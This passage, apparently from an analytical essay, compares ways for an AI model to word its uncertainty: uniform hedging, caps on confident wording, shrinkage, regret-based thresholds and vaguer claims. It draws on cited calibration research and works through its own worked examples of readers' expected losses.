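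Roulston and Smith then vary how intolerant people are of false alarms. A higher warning threshold helps most when people are mildly intolerant and high-probability forecasts are fairly common. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, it can more than halve the expected cost. When the event is rare and people respond only to near-certain warnings, it reduces the expected cost by less than 5%, because people heed hardly any warnings at any threshold.

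For an assistant, the warning is a hedge, and the reader complies by checking the answer. Uniform caution puts a warning on every answer, so its threshold is zero. In this model, compliance then also falls to zero, however slight the reader's intolerance. The high-stakes reader in the running example would lose 3,000, the same as with flat statements.

That is too extreme, because some of the blanket warnings in experiments did have an effect. A milder version is more realistic. In the running example, 70% of the hedged answers are right under uniform caution, compared with 55% under matching. If the high-stakes reader checks a share q of the hedged answers and acts on the rest, their loss is 3,000 − 2,000q under uniform caution and 3,000 − 1,400q under matching. Uniform caution is therefore better for this reader if they check the same share under both styles. Matching is better if they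 check hedged answers less than 70% as often under uniform caution as they would under matching (own calculations).

Nobody appears to have measured that ratio for AI answers. Roulston and Smith assumed their compliance formula, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood even for weather warnings. Someone who acts on a hedged answer may also never learn that the hedge was unnecessary, whereas the villagers in the fable could tell that no wolf had come. Readers can't be annoyed by false alarms they don't notice, so they might keep complying more readily than the villagers did.

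### Tuning out repeated hedges

Readers could also stop noticing a constant hedge because they have seen it so often. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports on a browser extension that warns ChatGPT and Claude users about risks as they chat. The paper cites evidence that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings, and recommends limiting redundant ones. It also calls for longer trials to find out whether people keep noticing useful warnings about AI after the novelty wears off.

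There is little direct evidence on AI disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people how much disclaimers had influenced their opinion of short texts. For texts about AI, a banner at the top scored 3.11 out of 5, which Todkar takes as a sign that people overlook such banners. But participants who had seen no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12, so the ratings can't be a good measure of a disclaimer's influence. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect.

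Frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore warnings. In *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 alerts warning air traffic controllers that aircraft were getting too close to each other. Despite a high rate of false alarms, controllers don't seem to have become less responsive, and they often redirected aircraft before the alert. But they could see the traffic for themselves, and most people who ask an assistant a question have no comparable way to check the answer.

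Explanations may also help. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing on public warnings, reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning. A confidence-matched model could give a reason with each hedge, such as that its sources disagree about how long smoked mackerel keeps. A constant hedge can't do this, because the same words also appear on answers that give no particular cause for doubt. Whether such reasons would keep readers checking after months of use is untested.

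## Caps, shrinkage and other designs in between

A developer can turn a model's internal confidence into wording with rules that fall between using one hedge for every answer and matching the wording fully to that confidence. These rules differ in what the developer has to know beforehand, which errors they correct and how much useful information they lose.

### Capping the firmest wording

A *cap on assertiveness* is an upper limit on how confident the wording may sound, however confident the model is. Below the limit, the wording follows the model's confidence. To set a cap, the developer only has to know how often the firmest answers are right.

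In the running example, the firm answers are right 80% of the time but sound 95% sure. Suppose the developer rewords these answers so that they sound 80% sure to readers, and leaves the hedged answers alone. The high-stakes reader, who acts only on answers that seem more than 90% likely to be right, now checks everything and loses 1,000 instead of 1,600. The other two readers behave as before, because 80% is still above their thresholds.

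| Style | Firm answers sound | Hedged answers sound | High stakes | Medium stakes | Low stakes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching without a cap | 95% | 40% | 1,600 | 880 | 640 | 0.2175 |
| Cap at 80% | 80% | 40% | 1,000 | 880 | 640 | 0.204 |
| Cap at 80%, hedged answers raised | 80% | 55% | 1,000 | 880 | 600 | 0.195 |
| Uniform caution, perceived as 70% | 70% | 70% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.21 |

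*Own calculations.*

Even with the cap, the hedged answers sound 40% sure but are right 55% of the time, so the low-stakes reader still makes 400 needless checks. Wording these answers to sound 55% sure removes those checks. Both levels then sound as reliable as they are, and no reader, whatever their threshold, does worse than under uniform caution that readers perceive as 70% sure.

Readers whose thresholds are above the cap check every answer, so they keep the protection of uniform caution if the firm answers turn out to be much worse than the developer thought.

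The cap's drawback is that it hides differences among the firm answers. Suppose 200 of the 600 are 98% right and the model can tell which ones. If these had their own wording level, the high-stakes reader would act on them, losing 40 on their four errors and 800 on checking the rest, or 840 in total instead of 1,000. Without them, the other 400 firm answers are right only 71% of the time, so their wording has to become more cautious. If it does, the medium-stakes reader starts checking them and loses 816 instead of 880 (own calculations).

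The developer also needs a phrase that readers take to mean about 80%. They could start with the large set of hedging expressions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), which people rated for confidence. The paper also provides a small model that converts a hedge into a score. Ratings of isolated phrases may not hold within a capped style, though, because readers judge a phrase partly by the others the same model uses, as the geography quiz with two AI agents showed. If "probably" is the firmest wording an assistant ever uses, regular users may come to read it as a plain statement, and the cap would slowly stop working.

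### Setting the cap from test data

The developer first fixes the rule that separates firm answers from hedged ones, then grades a fresh random sample of the firm answers. The order matters, because a rule tuned on the same sample will look better than it is. If 480 of 600 are right, the estimate is 80%. A one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is about

0.80 − 1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 600) = 0.77.

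The developer then picks wording that readers take to mean no more than 77%. In the running example this changes nobody's loss, because 77% is still above the medium-stakes reader's threshold of 75%. A smaller test, with 80 right answers out of 100, would lower the bound to about 73%, so the medium-stakes reader would check everything and lose 1,000 instead of 880 (own calculations).

A developer who cared only about average losses could use the 80% estimate itself, because a reader's expected loss depends on the expected accuracy, not on how uncertain the estimate is. Using the lower bound protects against a sample that overstates accuracy by chance, but when the sample is small, the bound falls well below the estimate and makes the wording more cautious than the estimate warrants.

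Checking one or two wording levels takes much less data than checking a whole range of confidence values. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues found in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that flexible calibration curves are unreliable in small samples, and they suggest at least 200 patients who had the event and 200 who didn't. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, collecting 200 errors would mean grading about 4,000 answers (own calculation).

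The bound allows only for chance variation among questions like those in the test. If users start asking different questions, or the developer updates the model, it no longer guarantees anything. In the earlier example of a language in which firm answers are right only 60% of the time, the medium-stakes reader still acts on all 600 firm answers if the cap stays at 80%. This reader loses 960 to errors and 400 to checking the other answers, a total of 1,360, compared with 1,000 under uniform caution. The high-stakes reader loses 1,000, compared with 2,800 without the cap (own calculations). An outdated cap therefore still protects readers who need more confidence than it allows before they act, but it harms those who need slightly less.

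### Shrinking every expressed confidence

*Shrinkage* moves every expressed confidence part of the way towards overall accuracy. If c is the model's internal confidence in an answer and a is its overall accuracy, the rule is

expressed confidence = a + s(c − average c).

With s = 0, every answer gets the same hedge. With s = 1, the wording follows the model's confidence fully, apart from a correction to its average. If readers take the wording as intended, the Brier score is

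a(1 − a) − 2s × (covariance of c and correctness) + s² × (variance of c).

This is lowest when s equals the covariance divided by the variance, which is the slope of correctness on confidence from the break-even analysis. So the developer has to estimate the slope, the average confidence and the overall accuracy from test data.

Suppose the model's internal confidence in the running example is 95% for firm answers and 40% for hedged ones, with an average of 73%. The best s is 0.25 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.45. The firm answers then get 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.22 = 0.80 and the hedged ones get 0.70 − 0.45 × 0.33 = 0.55, which are their true accuracies. The match is exact because there are only two confidence levels, and a straight line can always pass through two points.

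Choosing too small a slope s does little damage. If s is a fraction k of its best value, the style keeps 2k − k² of the greatest possible improvement over uniform caution, so half the best slope keeps three quarters of it. At twice the best slope, there is no improvement (own calculations). Too small a slope is also the safer mistake for individual readers, because the muted wording stays between the uniform hedge and the truth. A developer who is unsure of the best slope should therefore err on the low side.

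With more than two levels, a straight line can fit badly. Suppose the model's confidence is 99% in the 200 answers from earlier that are right 98% of the time, 93% in the other 400 firm answers, which are right 71% of the time, and 40% in the hedged ones. The best line has a slope of 0.48 and assigns 83% to the first group and 80% to the second (own calculations). The model's confidence hardly differs between these two groups, so a line steep enough to separate them would greatly exaggerate other differences. Giving the first group its own wording level separates them without that exaggeration.

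Medical statisticians usually shrink on the log-odds scale, which keeps every result between 0 and 1. Van Calster and colleagues call a model weakly calibrated if its slope and average are right on that scale, and moderately calibrated if it is calibrated in the usual sense. They show by simulation that a weakly calibrated model can still give wrong risks over part of the range, for example when it omits an interaction between two predictors. In their analysis, only moderate calibration guarantees that decisions based on the model are never worse than treating everyone or no one. Shrinkage is meant to produce weak calibration, so a developer who uses it should still check the accuracy of each wording level afterwards.

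### Using only a few wording levels

In theory, replacing a continuous confidence signal with a few phrases loses little resolution. If the signal is calibrated and its values are evenly spread over some range, k equal wording levels keep 1 − 1/k² of its resolution. Two levels keep 75%, three keep 89% and five keep 96% (own calculation).

Evidence from human forecasters suggests that the rest can still matter. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts that people had given as numbers. Rounding the numbers to match common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made the forecasts less accurate. That is a good argument for fine distinctions when the forecaster can make them. Liu and Cohan's results on hedging phrases showed that current language models mostly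 can't do so in words, so an assistant with two or three levels probably gives up little that readers could have used.

A developer can keep a larger vocabulary and correct how the model uses it. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. They use test questions to work out which phrases the model should replace with others. For example, it might replace 30% of its uses of "likely" with "maybe". This method corrects the wording directly rather than correcting a number.

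They tested this on three models, each choosing from 12 phrases. They used half of each question set to fit the correction and the other half to test it. SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | Constant forecast | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 73% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
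| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 66% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 68% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 35% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 33% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 34% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

*Constant forecasts: own calculations.*

On TruthfulQA, all three models' phrases did clearly worse than a constant forecast before the correction and slightly better after it. Most of the improvement came from removing exaggeration. GPT-4o's and Claude's phrases were already fairly well calibrated on SciQ, so a correction fitted on SciQ would probably have done little for them on TruthfulQA.

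The scores also depend on what the phrases mean, and here GPT-4o supplied the meanings. Wang and colleagues found that this worked better than using meanings from a survey of people. But people read an assistant's answers, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement with people's interpretations before relying on the result.

### Different rules for different subjects

A cap or slope fitted to all questions together can be wrong for every individual subject. Wang and colleagues compared radiologists' chest X-ray reports with CT scans of the same patients, using 2,662 pairs of reports. The radiologists were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. A single correction for all their reports would have left at least one of these errors unchanged or made it worse.

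The same can happen in the running example. Suppose half of the 600 firm answers are about cooking and are right 95% of the time, and the other half are about tax and are right 65% of the time. The 80% cap matches their combined accuracy but isn't safe for a medium-stakes reader who asks only about tax. That reader acts on 300 firm answers, of which 105 are wrong, and loses 420, compared with 300 if they had checked every answer.

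A more careful developer would match wording to confidence only in subjects where tests show that the signal works, and use the same hedge everywhere else. Here that means firm wording for the 300 reliable cooking answers and one hedge for all tax answers. If readers interpret both correctly, and the hedged answers are split evenly between the subjects, the high-stakes reader loses 850, the medium-stakes reader 760 and the low-stakes reader 600. Each does at least as well as under the cap for all subjects (own calculations).

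This design needs a test for each subject and a reliable way to identify each question's subject. A tax question misclassified as cooking would get firmer wording than the model's test results on tax justify. Adding subjects also leaves fewer test questions for each. With 285 right answers out of 300, the lower bound for cooking is about 92%, which is high enough for the high-stakes reader to act, but 19 out of 20 would give a bound that is far too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same limit in medicine, where increasingly detailed subgroups soon contain too few patients to give reliable results.

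### Firmer limits where mistakes are costly

In the cost-loss model, OpenAI's request for extra caution where mistakes are serious looks like double counting, because readers already set higher confidence thresholds when the stakes are higher. If an answer about a drug dose really is 98% likely to be right, making it sound 80% sure only causes needless checks.

The case for a stakes rule depends on doubt about the 98%. Suppose there is some chance that the firm answers on this subject are right only 80% of the time, perhaps because users' questions differ from the test questions. For the high-stakes reader, who loses 10 from a mistake, capping the wording is worthwhile only if that chance is above 44%. For someone who loses 40, it is worthwhile if the chance is above 3%, so a doubt that the first reader can ignore may be a good reason for the second to check (own calculations).

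For dangerous subjects, the sensible version of the rule requires stronger evidence before allowing firm wording, such as a 99% confidence bound and more frequent retesting. Making every answer on those subjects sound doubtful would discard the existing evidence. Even the stricter evidence requirement burdens some people, because a student revising for a pharmacology exam may ask the same question as a nurse about to give an injection.

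### Thresholds that limit the worst-case regret

All these designs change the wording, but Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, leave the forecast unchanged and adjust the threshold at which someone acts on it. They assume only a limit α on the forecast's calibration error, without knowing its direction, and seek the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the user's outcome and the outcome the best fixed threshold would have given in hindsight.

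Their setting is medical treatment, but the rule carries over to a reader with a threshold t for acting on an answer. If every stated confidence is within α of the truth, the best threshold is still t as long as t lies between α and 1 − α. Above 1 − α it rises to

2t − (1 − α),

and once t exceeds 1 − α/2, the reader should never act without checking. A mirror-image rule applies near zero.

Stated confidence needs adjusting near the top of the scale because the possible errors there are lopsided. If an answer sounds 95% sure and can be off by up to 15 points (α = 0.15), its true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, a range whose midpoint is 90%. A reader whose threshold for acting is between 90% and 95% therefore has more to regret from acting than from checking, even though the answer sounds sure enough. In the middle of the scale, the possible errors are the same size in both directions,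 so no adjustment is needed.

Rothblum and Yona derive a second rule for the case where α limits only the average calibration error (the ECE). Individual errors can then exceed α, and for t above 1 − α the threshold rises faster, to the smaller of αt/(1 − t) and 1. With the running example's ECE of 0.15, the high-stakes reader should never act without checking, which reduces their loss from 1,600 to 1,000. The other two readers' thresholds do not change, and their losses stay at 880 and 640. The cap at 80% gives exactly the same results.

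The two approaches differ for readers in between. The exaggerated firm answers harm a reader with a threshold of 0.83, but the regret rule leaves that threshold unchanged. The cap protects this reader because the developer knows that the firm answers are overconfident, and knowing the direction of the error helps more here than knowing its size. The regret rule has to allow for errors in either direction (own calculations).

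Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained a model on few patients, the adjusted thresholds led to better decisions than the usual ones. With more training data, assuming a large α made decisions too cautious and lost much of the model's value. The rule based on the largest error in any group was often too cautious even when it used the model's actual error, so Rothblum and Yona preferred the ECE version.

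They also looked at patients who had been short of oxygen before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for this group, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better to ignore it. Using the ECE rule with α = 0.2 almost eliminated that harm. An assistant faces a similar problem with unfamiliar questions, but its developer must guess how large α will be before the questions arrive.

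Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study how to act on forecasts with weaker guarantees than full calibration. They derive a cautious rule, which has the best worst-case payoff and lies between trusting the forecast completely and ignoring it. Once the forecast is *decision-calibrated*, the rule is to take it at face value. Decision-calibrated roughly means that the forecast is right on average within each set of cases that lead the user to the same action. In experiments on two datasets, the cautious rule did better when conditions changed in ways the guarantee allowed, and lost little when they didn't.

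This weaker condition is easier for an assistant to meet for any one reader. Suppose two equally common wording levels sound 80% and 90% sure, but the answers at both are right 85% of the time. A reader with a threshold of 75% acts on all of them, and on average they are as reliable as they sound. But a reader with a threshold of 87% acts only on the answers that sound 90% sure, which are overconfident. The weaker condition therefore helps a developer little when there are many kinds of readers.

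Few readers would adjust their own thresholds by formula, so the approach is more practical when software makes the decision, such as whether an assistant should run a web search before it answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model's awareness of its own uncertainty should govern this kind of choice.

### Making the claim less specific

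A model can replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that it has better reason to believe, instead of hedging the original. Asked how long smoked mackerel keeps in the freezer, it could answer "between one and three months" instead of "I think about two months". That is all the reader needs if the fish has been there for two weeks, but if it has been there for ten, the range doesn't settle whether it is still good.

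A model can instead decline to answer doubtful questions, but it then also withholds many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even at an AUROC of 0.85 it would have to withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

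In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme use test data to choose how vague an answer should be. They ask a model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. Starting from the most common answer, they add similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and a language model writes a claim that covers each set. Larger sets produce vaguer claims. They then use test questions with known answers to find how large the sets must be for the claims to reach a target accuracy, with a statistical procedure that limits the chance of choosing sets that are too small.

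In one example, the question is where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's most common answer, Kyiv, is wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" is also wrong, but it is right without "central or eastern".

On SimpleQA, the method let Llama 3 8B, a small model, exceed GPT-4o's accuracy of 38.2%. This comparison favors the small model, because the grading accepted any vaguer claim consistent with the right answer, while GPT-4o had answered specifically. Comparing the method with declining to answer is fairer, since both used the same 100 samples. On SimpleQA, the vaguer claims were much more accurate than the answers left after the model had declined a similar share. The accuracy of the claims also stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, so the method wasn't simply producing truisms. But the claims became steadily less informative as accuracy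 rose.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the idea to long answers, where one wrong date can appear among forty correct facts. The model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each. When its confidence in a claim falls below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. It then reassembles the answer.

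They measure how much information a claim carries by how far it narrows down the possibilities. If N people are in a database and n of them fit the claim, its information is

1 − log n ÷ log N.

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

Goren and colleagues compared making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them, using five models' biographies and other long factual answers. They measured the average share of unsupported claims across different levels of retained information. For GPT-5.2's biographies, this average was 36% lower when doubtful claims were made vaguer than when they were deleted. Across all five models, the average reduction was 21% for biographies and 13% for the other answers. But in a small test with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, rewriting raised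 the average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds.

They also choose the confidence threshold from test data. For each test claim they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct, then set the overall threshold high enough for the desired share of claims. The guarantee requires new claims to behave like random draws from the same pool as the test claims. That is doubtful even when the subject stays the same, because claims in the same biography tend to be right or wrong together. When Goren and colleagues set thresholds on general questions and applied them to biographies, error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets but were worse than on the original questions.

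More accurate answers are not always more useful. Goren and colleagues had a language model compare 100 vaguer answers with the originals, and it preferred the vaguer answer in 58 cases and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with it on 25. But for the 20 answers from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models tested, the judging model preferred the original 12 times and the vaguer version 3 times. Often the original had no more errors than the vaguer version, so the rewriting had only removed detail. As models improve, vagueness will help with fewer of their claims, and choosing which claims to make vaguer will matter more.

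A model could also combine the two approaches and write "almost certainly between one and three months, and probably about two". The reader then gets both a range that is safe to act on and the model's best guess. Neither paper compared its method with this combination.

### The honesty objection

If a model is 95% confident in an answer and a cap makes it sound 80% sure, the wording understates the model's confidence. Uniform caution does the same to every confident answer. The rule about confidence in Anthropic's constitution, read literally, forbids both.

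Yona and colleagues give the fullest defence of this position. They argue that wording should match the model's internal state, and they treat the outside world as a separate matter. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They call confident errors "honest mistakes" and say the remedy is more knowledge. They also consider matching wording to the internal state more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model already contains everything needed to do it.

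Faithfulness scores build in the same idea, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to do well on them. If a model is 95% confident in an answer but its wording is capped at 80%, the answer scores 0.85 instead of 1, even if such answers are right exactly 80% of the time (own calculation).

The reply is that readers don't use an assistant's wording to learn about its internal state. Someone deciding whether to refreeze mackerel wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, and a wrong answer does the same harm even if it was honest. Knowing that the model would repeat its answer helps only if repeated answers tend to be true. On this view, wording should convey how often similar answers have been right in tests. Forecast centres already correct their models' probabilities before publishing them, and few people would call the corrected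 forecasts dishonest.

It is also unclear which internal number counts as the belief. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 97%, but its separately stated belief averaged 55% on the same moves. A person who feels 95% sure, but knows they have been right 80% of the time when they felt that sure, can honestly say 80%. If a model adjusts for its own record in the same way, its corrected confidence is its belief, and most of the conflict disappears.

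That answer works well for shrinkage and for a cap set at the measured accuracy of the top level. It doesn't justify a cap that also covers answers known to be right 98% of the time, or a constant hedge on subjects where tests have shown the signal to be good. In those cases the developer's own evidence supports firmer wording, and weaker wording is less than candid and leads readers to make needless checks.

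The reply is weakest on subjects where nobody has tested the model. There is no demonstrated reliability to go by, and a strict version of the rule would have the model hedge indefinitely on every new subject. The model's reported confidence would give readers some information, though they can't yet know how reliable it is. The model could address both concerns by stating its confidence and its track record separately: "I'm fairly sure it's two months, but about one in five of my answers like this is wrong." That is too long for every answer, but it represents both the model's confidence and its accuracy correctly.
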